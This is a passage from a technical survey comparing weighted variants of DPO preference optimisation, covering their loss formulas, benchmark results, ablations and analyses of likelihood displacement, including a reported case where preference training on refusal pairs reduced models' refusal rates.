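| Gemma 2 9B, instruct | – | 53.2 | 54.7 | – | 59.1 | 67.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | – | 20.9 | 25.8 | – | 39.5 | 43.5 |

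On eight mathematics benchmarks, a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters averaged 51.6% with DPO, 53.7% with SimPO and 56.8% with Uni-DPO. The 1.5-billion-parameter version averaged 42.1%, 45.7% and 49.5%, respectively.

Peng and colleagues then removed one component at a time from the two Llama models:

| Version | Base, AlpacaEval 2 | Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | Base, Arena-Hard | Instruct, Arena-Hard |
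|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Uni-DPO | 23.8 | 47.2 | 23.9 | 37.3 |
| No quality factor | 19.7 | 44.7 | 22.8 | 36.1 |
| No performance factor | 22.1 | 44.2 | 21.4 | 37.0 |
| No length normalisation | 5.2 | 47.0 | 2.7 | 38.4 |
| No likelihood term | 22.4 | 46.2 | 23.3 | 37.6 |

Length normalisation matters most on the base model. Without it, the model scores slightly below its starting point of 5.7% on AlpacaEval 2. The performance factor adds 1.7 and 3.0 points on AlpacaEval 2, where the raw win rates have standard errors of 1.4 and 1.8 points, so it is plausible but uncertain that favouring hard pairs helps. The likelihood term has a smaller effect, and the evidence for its score threshold is mixed. Applying the term to all chosen responses, regardless of score, raises the base model's AlpacaEval score to 24.7% but lowers its Arena-Hard score to 20.2%.

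### What counts as a hard pair

FocalPO measures difficulty with the implicit reward, so a pair is hard if the chosen response has become less likely relative to the rejected one since training began. Uni-DPO's performance factor uses only the policy's probabilities, so a pair is hard if the chosen response is not sufficiently more likely per token than the rejected one.

At the start of training, FocalPO gives every pair the same weight, while Uni-DPO's weights vary between pairs. For example, with β = 2 and τ = 0.8, a pair whose chosen response has an average log-probability of −1.2 and whose rejected response has one of −1.0 starts with a Uni-DPO weight of 0.45, before the quality factor is applied. Swapping the two averages lowers the weight to 0.29.

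This also leaves a gap in FocalPO's motivation, because Chen and colleagues' rankings compare the policy's own probabilities. FocalPO treats a pair with a margin of 2 as easy and gives it almost exactly DPO's weight, even if the rejected response is still more likely under the policy. It therefore doesn't help correct pairs that stay misranked because the reference model strongly favours the wrong response.

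FocalPO mainly reduces DPO's weight on pairs with negative margins, while Uni-DPO almost removes pairs with large positive margins. Both changes could help, and a weight that is low at both extremes would combine them, as the fixed multiplier σ(u) tested by Qu and colleagues does. Uni-DPO does conflict with FocalPO's test of the focal loss, which also reduces the weight of well-fitted pairs but performed worse than DPO.

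Two studies of data selection disagree in a similar way. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, call a pair hard if it has a high DPO loss under models trained on other parts of the data. They split the dataset in half three times, trained a model on each half and scored the pairs in the other half. Training only on the easier half of UltraFeedback gave length-controlled win rates of 27.1% for Mistral 7B and 24.9% for Llama 3 8B. DPO on the full dataset gave 15.1% and 18.2%, according to figures they took from the SimPO paper.

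However, removing hard pairs reduced Mistral's accuracy on grade-school mathematics to 14.5%, compared with 30.4% after ordinary DPO. Gao and colleagues attribute this partly to answers in the wrong format and partly to the loss of mathematical examples, many of which were among the hard pairs. Keeping 60% of the data instead of 50% raised accuracy to 28.6%.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, did the reverse and kept only the hardest 10%. They measured each pair's margin under a separate Llama 3 model that was already preference-trained, and selected the pairs with the lowest margins, including negative ones. They then trained a Tülu 3 model on these pairs with DPO. With pairs from UltraFeedback, it reached 18.4%, the same as with the full dataset, while a random 10% gave 17.5%. Across four datasets, the hard pairs beat the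 random ones by 0.9 to 1.3 points.

Qi and colleagues argue that pairs with small margins have larger gradients, but they measure those margins with the scoring model. In the model being trained, every DPO margin starts at 0. Their measure probably identifies pairs whose responses a well-trained model finds hard to tell apart, whereas Gao and colleagues' measure predicts which pairs will be hard for the model in training to learn. The advantage of Qi and colleagues' hard pairs is also much smaller than the gain Gao and colleagues found from dropping their own hard pairs, since even a random 10% of the data did nearly as well as the full set.

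### Does quality filtering explain the difference?

One possible explanation is that favouring hard pairs works only after the bad data have been removed. Uni-DPO scores the quality of the pairs, which FocalPO's test with the focal loss did not do. Peng and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.08) between the judge's score gap and the margin of a trained Qwen model on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, so difficulty alone cannot identify the pairs in which one response is clearly better.

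But Uni-DPO's quality factor barely filters anything. The chosen response normally has the higher score, so the factor lies between 1/2 and 1. GapPO gives a pair with a score gap of 3.6 twelve times the weight of one with a gap of 0.3, whereas Uni-DPO's quality factor gives it only 1.7 times the weight. The performance factor affects the weights far more. Even with the lowest possible quality factor, a pair with nearly tied scores and a margin of −4 has about 100 times the weight of a pair with a large score gap and a margin of 2.

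The ablations do not settle the question either. Without the quality factor, the base Llama model still scored 19.7%, above DPO's 15.5%, but that version also had length normalisation, which Meng and colleagues found can by itself improve DPO on a base model. Peng and colleagues did not report a run with neither factor. If that run scored above 19.7%, favouring hard pairs would be harmful without the quality factor. The full model's lead over the version without the performance factor would then suggest that quality weighting makes favouring hard pairs useful.

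Label noise could also explain the fall in performance, but Gao and colleagues found evidence that it is not the main cause. Reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs did not prevent the fall. Reversing them all also corrupts the correct labels, so this result shows only that most of the labels were not wrong. In a more selective test, where a reward model decided which labels to reverse, DPO improved by only 0.3 points on Mistral and 0.9 on Llama.

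Gao and colleagues instead propose that hard pairs exceed the model's capacity. When they trained Qwen 2.5 models on pairs sorted from easy to hard, the share of the data that gave the best results rose from 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for the 14-billion-parameter one. Uni-DPO's mathematics results fit this account and the noise account equally well. Peng and colleagues sampled eight solutions per problem from the model itself and discarded problems on which all eight were wrong, so the model could solve the remaining problems at least sometimes. They also checked the final answers, which made the labels unusually reliable.

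An experiment could separate these explanations by using one dataset in which several independent raters have checked a random half of the labels. It would train models of several sizes on each half with plain DPO, FocalPO at γ = 0.05 and the focal loss at γ = 0.3, which shifts the weights about as strongly as FocalPO but in the opposite direction, with a separate learning-rate search for each method. If wrong labels are the problem, favouring hard pairs should improve results on the checked half and worsen them on the unchecked half. If model capacity is the problem, favouring hard pairs should worsen results on both halves, but less so in larger models.

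The same runs should be done with both measures of difficulty, DPO's margin and the policy's probability gap per token. If whether it is better to favour easy or hard pairs depends on the measure, the two methods differ mainly in how they define a hard pair. Every run should also be done with and without the quality factor, which is the comparison missing from Uni-DPO's ablations.

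## WPO: weighting pairs by the current model's probability

Weighted preference optimisation (WPO) weights a pair by how likely the current policy is to generate its two responses, whereas FocalPO and Uni-DPO weight it by how well the policy separates them. DPO usually trains on off-policy data, meaning responses from other models or an earlier version of the policy. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) object in *WPO* that DPO then gives a pair that the policy would almost never produce the same influence as one that it produces often. Training on on-policy data, sampled from the current policy, avoids this problem, but generating and labelling new responses throughout training is expensive, so WPO reweights the existing pairs instead.

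### Imitating fresh samples

The derivation treats the dataset as a lookup table of labelled pairs. Imagine drawing a prompt, sampling two responses from the current policy and keeping them only if the table contains that pair. Nobody could do this in practice, because the policy would almost never reproduce two recorded responses word for word. But with unlimited draws, each recorded pair would turn up in proportion to π_θ(y_w|x) π_θ(y_l|x). Running DPO on the pairs kept is therefore the same as running it on the original dataset with this product as an outside multiplier:

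ℓ = −w(x, y_w) w(x, y_l) log σ(u), with w(x, y) = π_θ(y|x)

The multiplier depends on the policy, but WPO treats it as a constant when computing the gradient. Otherwise, training could lower the loss by making both responses less likely.

Raw probabilities make this multiplier unusable. Suppose that every response has 100 tokens, with a geometric mean token probability of 0.9 for both responses in pair A and 0.6 for both in pair B. The multipliers are then 0.9^200 and 0.6^200, so A counts about 10^35 times as much as B. Zhou and colleagues therefore use the geometric mean itself:

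w(x, y) = exp( (1/|y|) log π_θ(y|x) )

This reduces the multipliers to 0.81 for A and 0.36 for B.

| Pair | u = −4 | u = 0 | u = 2 | u = 6 | Fitted margin, p = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any (DPO) | 0.982 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 1.10 |
| A | 0.795 | 0.405 | 0.097 | 0.002 | 1.10 |
| B | 0.354 | 0.180 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 1.10 |

As with GapPO, the fitted margin is the same as DPO's, because swapping the chosen and rejected responses leaves the multiplier w(x, y_w) w(x, y_l) unchanged.

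Unlike GapPO's multiplier, WPO's changes during training. At the start, A has 69% of the two pairs' combined weight. Suppose B's rejected response then becomes less likely, raising B's margin to 1, and nothing else changes. With β = 0.01, the value Zhou and colleagues used, B's multiplier falls from 0.36 to 0.13, and A's share rises to 92%, compared with 65% under DPO. With β = 0.1, the same margin requires a much smaller change in probability, so B's multiplier falls less and A's share rises to 82%.

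The multiplier also falls when both responses become less probable together, a change that DPO's weight does not reflect. WPO therefore slows training on pairs that the policy is becoming less likely to generate.

### Correcting for uncertainty

A low average token probability doesn't always mean that a response is off-policy. Where many continuations are reasonable, even the policy's own samples consist of fairly improbable tokens. Zhou and colleagues want all such samples to have a weight near 1, so they calibrate each token's probability against the policy's distribution at that position. "Greedy alignment" divides it by the probability of the likeliest token. "Sampled alignment", the default, divides it by the average probability of a token drawn from the policy:

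w(x, y) = exp( (1/|y|) Σ_t log[ π_θ(y_t) / Σ_v π_θ(v)² ] )

Here v runs over the vocabulary, and all probabilities are conditional on the prompt and the preceding tokens. If the policy always chose each token from three options with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a long response sampled from it would have a weight of about 0.41 without calibration, 0.68 with greedy alignment and 0.89 with sampled alignment.

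*InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the default weight for Gemma 2 9B. It averaged 0.91 on the model's own responses and 0.54 on responses from Qwen 2.5 72B. A typical pair of Gemma's own responses therefore has nearly three times the multiplier of a typical pair from Qwen.

### Chat experiments

Zhou and colleagues trained two models on two kinds of data, off-policy and hybrid. The off-policy data were 63,000 UltraFeedback pairs. For the hybrid data, they sampled five responses per prompt from the starting model, added one from GPT-4 Turbo and had GPT-4 Turbo score all six. The table gives length-controlled win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over five training runs.

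| Model and data | Before training | DPO | WPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, off-policy | 9.5 | 20.6 | 24.4 |
| Mistral 7B, hybrid | 9.5 | 37.9 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, off-policy | 26.0 | 28.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, hybrid | 26.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |

WPO's lead is more than four standard errors in the first three rows and about two in the last. Changing the data had a much larger effect. DPO scored 16 to 17 points higher with hybrid pairs than with off-policy pairs. WPO also reached 76.7% with Gemma 2 9B and hybrid data, but Zhou and colleagues report no DPO run for comparison.

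Calibration accounts for more than half of the gain on Mistral with off-policy data. WPO scored 22.0% without calibration, 23.0% with greedy alignment and 24.4% with sampled alignment. Adding the multiplier to other losses raised IPO from 25.0% to 29.4%, but SimPO only from 21.5% to 21.9%.

Using only the rejected response's weight worked about as well as using both. Using only the chosen response's weight was worse than full WPO and, in most settings, worse than DPO, possibly because the policy would often be unlikely to write a stronger model's good responses. Weighting by their probability then reduces the influence of the examples the policy could learn most from. The one-sided versions also change the fitted margin. If response A has a weight of 0.9, response B has 0.6 and 75% of raters prefer A, the margin is ln 2 = 0.69 with only the rejected response's weight and ln 4.5 = 1.50 with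 only the chosen one's. Using only the chosen response's weight therefore exaggerates preferences that the policy already shares.

When Zhou and colleagues trained Mistral for five passes over the data, DPO's performance fell sharply after the second pass, while WPO's held steady. The falling multiplier could explain the difference. On grade-school mathematics, though, WPO with hybrid data lowered Llama's accuracy from 75.8% to 66.7%, while DPO lowered it only to 75.1%.

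Wang and colleagues' results show when the multiplier helps and how unreliable it can be. They had Gemma rewrite Qwen's responses in its own style, and the resulting text had an average weight of 0.68. On these data, WPO beat DPO by 7.3 points on AlpacaEval 2. When Gemma instead continued from the first few tokens of a Qwen response, the average weight was 0.90 and WPO's lead shrank to 1.2 points, as one would expect if WPO corrects for off-policy data.

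With Llama 3 8B Instruct, however, WPO scored 37.4% on data of the second kind, compared with 50.6% for DPO. Wang and colleagues suspect catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during further training. The average weight on these data was about 0.9, so the multiplier should have had little effect. Unsuitable training settings therefore seem a more likely cause than the weighting.

Data closer to the policy is not always better either. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments with WPO, on-policy data worked better for Llama, but off-policy data worked slightly better for Mistral, whose own responses were weaker. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) finds that the most useful kind of data changes as alignment proceeds. According to *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), relying too heavily on on-policy data can destabilise training.

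### The missing denominator

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that WPO uses only half of the proper correction. To estimate an average over the current policy's responses from responses that another model, π_data, produced, one has to weight each pair by the importance ratio

[ π_θ(y_w|x) / π_data(y_w|x) ] · [ π_θ(y_l|x) / π_data(y_l|x) ]

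WPO drops the denominators, so the two weights agree, up to a constant, only if the source gives every response the same probability.

For instance, suppose the source produces one pair 80% of the time and another 20%, while the current policy produces both equally often. A dataset of 100 draws contains about 80 copies of the first pair and 20 of the second. WPO gives every copy the same multiplier, so the first pair gets 80% of the total weight. Weighting each copy by the ratio of its current-policy probability to its source probability, 0.5/0.8 for the first pair and 0.5/0.2 for the second, would give each pair half.

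Zhou and colleagues' derivation avoids this because their lookup table lists each pair only once. The derivation is correct for a policy restricted to the recorded pairs, but Ackermann and colleagues want the average over everything the policy might write. Long responses rarely repeat exactly, but similar ones recur, so how often the source produces each kind of response still affects the total weight that kind gets under WPO.

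The denominator is often unavailable. UltraFeedback contains responses from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders cannot compute. Ackermann and colleagues accept that assuming a uniform source may be reasonable when the true source is unknown.

Even with a known source, the ratio varies enormously. If the policy's log-probability exceeds the source's by 0.1 per token, the ratio for a pair of 200-token responses is e^40, or about 10^17. Normalising by length brings such ratios closer to 1, but *VESPO* (2026) and *ReSPO* (2026) point out that it introduces a bias in a reinforcement-learning method that uses it. With an average log-ratio of −0.1 per token, responses of 10 and 200 tokens both get a normalised weight of 0.90, but their true ratios are 0.37 and 2 × 10^−9.

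Ackermann and colleagues had the same variance problem when they used importance ratios to retrain a reward model during RLHF. They capped each pair's ratio at 10 and raised it to the power 0.001, so no weight could exceed 1.0023. Even a pair that had become e^50 times less likely would keep a weight of 0.95. With weights this close to 1, the ratio probably explains little of their method's success. In a single-run ablation on Reddit summaries, standard RLHF won 59.6% of comparisons with the reference summaries. Updating the reference model in the KL penalty raised this to 67.5%. The full method, which also retrained the reward model, reached 68.6% with two rounds of training and 71.7% with three.

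Ackermann and colleagues also compared WPO with DPO on pairs that the starting model had written, using length-normalised weights. They describe WPO's improvement as consistent, but it won only three of six comparisons:

| Task and model | DPO | WPO |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7 | 47.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1 | 77.1 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8 | 64.5 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3 | 71.5 |
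| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4 | 10.9 |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6 | 64.5 |

Only the first row is an average over several runs. Both methods also got worse with longer training on the summaries, so the stability that Zhou and colleagues observed does not hold everywhere.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, put the ratio into DPO itself, taking the reference model as the source. They prove that, if the reference model did produce the data, the ratio restores the link between DPO's quadratic term and the KL penalty, which otherwise holds only for fresh samples. Their multiplier equals 1 for every pair at the start, whereas WPO's differs between pairs from the first step. It can also be written as

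exp( (r_w + r_l) / β )

where r_w and r_l are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. DPO's own weight depends on the difference between these rewards, and the multiplier depends on their sum. If both log-probabilities fall by 5, the margin stays the same but the multiplier drops to 0.00005, which practically removes the pair from training.

Nguyen and colleagues cap the multiplier to limit its variance, although their printed formula has a maximum where a cap needs a minimum. In their summarisation experiments with β = 0.01, DPO peaked after 30 to 40% of the training data and then declined, while the ratio-weighted version kept improving or levelled off. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the ratio raised the win rate of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model from 71.1% to 74.0%. The reference model had not written those responses, so the ratio was not the proper correction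 there either. Its gain may come mainly from removing pairs whose responses have become unlikely, and WPO has a milder form of the same effect. Nguyen and colleagues did not test WPO, and Ackermann and colleagues applied the ratio only to a reward model, so neither study compares the two weights within DPO.

### Text-to-speech

Speech models that generate audio as a sequence of tokens can be trained with the same losses. In *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) took the chosen responses from recordings of people or from a stronger speech model, Qwen3-TTS, and the rejected responses from the model being trained. A speech recogniser transcribed the trained models' output. The table gives the word error rate of these transcripts in per cent, so lower is better.

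| Model and chosen speech | Before training | DPO | WPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice, recordings | 3.87 | 4.59 | 4.81 |
| CosyVoice, synthetic | 3.87 | 3.27 | 3.22 |
| GPT-SoVITS, recordings | 9.50 | 18.12 | 13.03 |
| GPT-SoVITS, synthetic | 9.50 | 7.54 | 7.59 |

The source of the chosen speech mattered more than the weighting. When the chosen speech came from recordings, DPO and WPO both made both models worse, although WPO damaged GPT-SoVITS much less than DPO did and lowered the probability of its original outputs far less. On a second test set, WPO had a lower error rate than DPO in only one of the four settings, again GPT-SoVITS with recordings.

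Vu and colleagues' weight is length-normalised but not calibrated, which may be why it made so little difference for CosyVoice. Before training, the geometric mean token probability was 0.065 for the recordings (off-policy) and 0.081 for the model's own speech (on-policy), so the weight barely distinguished the two.

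## DPOP and pointwise losses: separate weights for chosen and rejected responses

WPO's multiplier, like DPO's sigmoid, scales the gradient terms for the chosen and rejected responses by the same factor. No such weight can prevent a common side effect of DPO, in which the chosen response becomes less likely during training even though the margin grows. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. Several losses try to prevent it by giving the two responses separate coefficients.

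### One step on one pair

Let v_w = ∇log π_θ(y_w|x) and v_l = ∇log π_θ(y_l|x). A gradient step with learning rate η adds ηβg(u)(v_w − v_l) to the parameters. To a first approximation, each log-probability changes by the inner product of its own gradient with this step:

Δ log π_θ(y_w|x) ≈ ηβ g(u) ( ‖v_w‖² − v_w·v_l )

Δ log π_θ(y_l|x) ≈ ηβ g(u) ( v_w·v_l − ‖v_l‖² )

The chosen response therefore loses probability whenever v_w·v_l exceeds ‖v_w‖². A positive pair weight g(u) changes how far the probability falls but can't make it rise. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this coupling between the chosen and rejected gradients "gradient entanglement".

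A two-parameter model illustrates all three possible outcomes. Let v_w = (2, 1), so ‖v_w‖² = 5. The changes below are in units of ηβg(u).

| v_l | v_w·v_l | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 4 | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| (3, 2) | 8 | −3 | −5 | +2 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | +3 | +1 | +2 |

The gap grows by 2 in every row, so the DPO loss is the same for all of them. A negative weight, such as IPO's when the gap exceeds its target, would raise the chosen response's probability in the middle row but also narrow the gap.

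The gradients of other pairs in a batch also change the probability of a chosen response. Giving less weight to the pairs that cause displacement can therefore reduce it.

Yuan and colleagues trained models on Reddit summaries and saw both log-probabilities rise in some runs and fall in others. The rejected gradient was often longer, which favours a joint fall. In simplified models, they show that the inner product grows as the two responses share more tokens. One of their remedies is to divide each gradient by its own length. If φ is the angle between the gradients, the chosen log-probability then changes in proportion to ‖v_w‖(1 − cos φ) and the rejected one in proportion to −‖v_l‖(1 − cos φ). Both move in the right direction, but slowly when the gradients are nearly parallel, as in the middle row, where cos φ is 0.992.

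### Where the probability goes

Razin and colleagues reproduced displacement with a single prompt and one-token responses. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. They fine-tuned each model on the chosen tokens, then ran DPO on one prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Other meanings that gained |
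|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | – |

In the last row, the probability moved to other spellings of "yes". Razin and colleagues call this kind of shift benign, and a shift to a substantially worse response catastrophic. The results were similar with IPO and without the initial fine-tuning. Displacement evidently doesn't require any of the causes earlier researchers had proposed: limited model capacity, large datasets or the fine-tuning stage.

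The cause lies in how the network represents tokens. Its last layer computes the logit of token z as the inner product of a hidden embedding h, which represents the text so far, and the token's unembedding W_z. A DPO step moves h in the direction W_w − W_l, which changes the logit of every token z in proportion to W_z·(W_w − W_l). Suppose that "No" has the unembedding (2, 1), "Never" has (3, 2) and "Yes" has (−2, −1). The direction is then (−1, −1), so the logit of "No" changes by −3, that of "Never" by −5 and that of "Yes" by +3. Subtracting "Never" has removed most of what the two negative answers have in common. (The step also updates the unembeddings themselves, which partly counteracts the fall.)

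For longer responses, the theory leads to the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H_w and H_l be the sums of the hidden embeddings along the chosen and rejected responses. The score is

CHES = H_w·H_l − ‖H_w‖²

This has the same form as the first-order condition, with hidden embeddings in place of gradients. In the exact expression, each product of embeddings has its own coefficient. Razin and colleagues set every coefficient to 1 because they found that most of them were positive.

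To test the score, they trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs from five points in the score's distribution. The log-probability of the chosen responses always fell more in groups with higher scores, and it rose in the lowest-scoring groups. Neither the edit distance between the responses nor the similarity of their final embeddings predicted displacement.

### How training on refusals reduced refusals

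Displacement can defeat the purpose of safety training. Razin and colleagues took unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench and sampled two responses to each from the model they were about to train. A judge model classified the responses, and refusals ranked above compliance. When both responses were of the same type, a reward model determined which was preferred.

After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct. Refusal rates on test prompts fell similarly. The models already refused most requests, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. Training on those pairs moved probability from refusals to harmful answers.

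Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores prevented the fall. Adding a fine-tuning term on the chosen response also prevented it, but filtering raised the refusal rate more. A pair of refusals contains no information about whether to refuse, so the experiment also shows the harm in turning ties into definite labels. A gap multiplier like GapPO's, applied to the refusal judgement alone, would have given these pairs zero weight.

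### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) offers another explanation, based on the softmax function that turns logits into probabilities. Lowering one token's log-probability raises the logit of every other token in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely token gains most. Suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and a gradient step of size 1 lowers the log-probability of the last. The new probabilities are 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. The most likely token gains 0.10, mostly from the second and third tokens, because the penalised token had only 0.01 to lose. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect and show that it is worse when the rejected token is already unlikely, as is common with off-policy data.

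In experiments with Pythia and Qwen models, the probability of every kind of response tracked fell during DPO, including rephrasings of the chosen response. But the log-probability of the model's most likely next tokens, given the preceding part of the chosen response, rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes.

Their remedy is to fine-tune on both responses before DPO, which makes the rejected one more likely when DPO begins. With ChatGPT as the judge, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons against the standard pipeline's model before DPO and 69% after four passes of DPO. With Claude as the judge, it won 47% and 60%.

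But squeezing alone cannot explain displacement. For one-token responses, the update that raises the chosen token contains the same softmax term as the update that lowers the rejected token, with the opposite sign, so the two terms cancel. If h is fixed, the step changes only two logits, raising the chosen one and lowering the rejected one. Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen token never loses probability in this case. In longer responses, the terms no longer cancel exactly once the responses diverge, because the tokens that follow have different preceding text.

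Later work builds on the squeezing account. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds the effect in models that process images and text, and attributes it to "easy negatives", rejected responses whose gradient stays too large even when the loss is already small. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to errors that grow rapidly in directions where the loss curves steeply, and proposes an optimiser that penalises such curvature. The paper treats squeezing and likelihood displacement as the same thing, which the one-token result contradicts.

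In Yan and colleagues' small network, the probability of the correct responses rose and then fell. They attribute the fall to DPO's derivatives with respect to the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. The derivative for the rejected response is π_θ(y_w|x)/π_θ(y_l|x) times as large as the one for the chosen response. If the chosen response has probability 0.1 and the rejected one 0.001, the ratio is 100. They conclude that DPO degenerates into suppressing the rejected response and loses control of the chosen response's probability.

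However, training changes probabilities only indirectly, by adjusting the model's parameters. The derivatives with respect to the two log-probabilities always have the same size, βσ(−u), so the growing ratio cannot by itself make the chosen response's probability fall. Yan and colleagues' explanation of that fall also relies on the tokens and patterns that the two responses share, which correspond to the overlap in the first-order calculation.

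### DPOP

Giving each response its own coefficient turns the gradient into

∇ℓ = −β ( A v_w − B v_l )

When the gradients overlap, the chosen response gains probability if A/B is above v_w·v_l/‖v_w‖², and the rejected one loses it if A/B is below ‖v_l‖²/(v_w·v_l). Some ratio always satisfies both conditions unless the gradients are parallel, but the range can be very narrow. In the middle row of the two-parameter example, it runs from 1.6 to 1.625. SimPO already has unequal coefficients, with a ratio of |y_l|/|y_w|. This gives the chosen response more weight when the rejected one is longer, as it typically is in pairs with high CHES scores.

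Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024), in *Smaug*, introduced DPO-positive (DPOP), which subtracts a penalty from the margin when the chosen response is less likely than under the reference model. With r_w and r_l again for the two implicit rewards, the loss is

ℓ = −log σ( r_w − r_l − λ max(0, −r_w) )

If r_w is positive, this is the DPO loss. If r_w is negative, the expression inside the sigmoid becomes z = (1 + λ)r_w − r_l, and differentiating gives

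∇ℓ = −β σ(−z) [ (1 + λ) v_w − v_l ]

The ratio A/B jumps from 1 to 1 + λ. In the middle row, λ = 1 gives a ratio of 2, which is too high because the chosen log-probability rises by 2 and the rejected one by 3, in units of ηβσ(−z), so the gap shrinks. Once the chosen response is back at its reference probability, the penalty switches off and the DPO gradient lowers it again. With small steps and constant gradients, training alternates between the two regimes at an average ratio of 1.6. The chosen response then stays at its reference probability while the rejected log-probability falls by 0.2 per unit of training instead of 5, so on such pairs DPOP separates the two responses much more slowly than DPO.

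### Cal-DPO, NCA and APO-zero

Three other losses give each response a coefficient that depends on its own implicit reward. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, add two squared errors to a DPO loss without β:

ℓ = −log σ(ρ) + ( r_w/β − 1/(2β) )² + ( r_l/β + 1/(2β) )²

The squared terms pull r_w towards 1/2 and r_l towards −1/2. With β = 0.1, that means raising the chosen response's log-probability by 5 and lowering the rejected response's by 5.

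Noise contrastive alignment (NCA) comes from Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*. It trains the policy to tell whether a single response came from the optimal policy or from the reference model. For preference pairs, the loss is

ℓ = −log σ(r_w) − ½ log σ(−r_w) − ½ log σ(−r_l)

D’Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, propose APO-zero, with the loss −σ(r_w) + σ(r_l). Differentiating the three losses gives these coefficients, up to a constant factor:

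| Loss | Chosen, A | Rejected, B |
|---|---|---|
| Cal-DPO | σ(−ρ) + (1 − 2r_w)/β | σ(−ρ) + (1 + 2r_l)/β |
| NCA | 1 − (3/2)σ(r_w) | ½σ(r_l) |
| APO-zero | σ(r_w)σ(−r_w) | σ(r_l)σ(−r_l) |

The margin alone no longer determines the weights, so the next table splits each test margin u equally, with r_w = u/2 and r_l = −u/2. An extra column shows a displaced pair with r_w = −1 and r_l = −3, whose margin is also 2. Each cell gives A and then B, with β = 0.1 for Cal-DPO and λ = 1 for DPOP.

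| Loss | u = −4 | u = 0 | u = 2 | u = 6 | Displaced, u = 2 | Fitted margin, p = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.98, 0.98 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.002, 0.002 | 0.12, 0.12 | 1.10 |
| DPOP | 2.00, 1.00 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.002, 0.002 | 0.54, 0.27 | 1.10 |
| Cal-DPO | 51, 51 | 10.5, 10.5 | −10, −10 | −50, −50 | 30, −50 | 0.48 |
| NCA | 0.82, 0.44 | 0.25, 0.25 | −0.10, 0.13 | −0.43, 0.02 | 0.60, 0.02 | 1.10 |
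| APO-zero | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.20, 0.05 | none |

At the start of training, A equals B in every row, so the first step has the same direction as DPO's and can still lower the chosen response's probability. The losses differ from DPO only once the implicit rewards have moved. With constant gradients from the middle row of the two-parameter example, NCA lowers r_w to about −0.2 before raising it. At β = 0.1, this means the chosen response's log-probability falls by about 2.

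Cal-DPO behaves much like IPO applied to each response separately. Its sigmoid term supplies only 0.5 of the initial coefficient of 10.5. On the displaced pair, B is negative, so Cal-DPO also pushes the rejected response back up. NCA stops raising a chosen response at r_w = ln 2 and pushes it up harder the further it has fallen. APO-zero's coefficients are largest at zero and shrink in both directions, so it does little to raise a chosen response that has already fallen far. If raters disagree, APO-zero's expected loss keeps falling as the majority's margin grows, so no finite margin minimises it.

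NCA recovers the Bradley-Terry margin for two responses considered in isolation. More generally, let q̄(y) again be the probability that raters prefer y to a random response from the source of the data. Setting the expected coefficient of y to zero gives

e^r = 2 q̄(y)

The implicit reward r is positive only for responses that win more than half of their comparisons.

Xiao and colleagues found that, during training on UltraFeedback, the implicit reward of chosen responses fell below zero with DPO but stayed positive with Cal-DPO. Chen and colleagues report that the likelihood of chosen responses fell with DPO and rose with NCA, which also did better on mathematics and coding.

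### When a falling chosen likelihood is harmless

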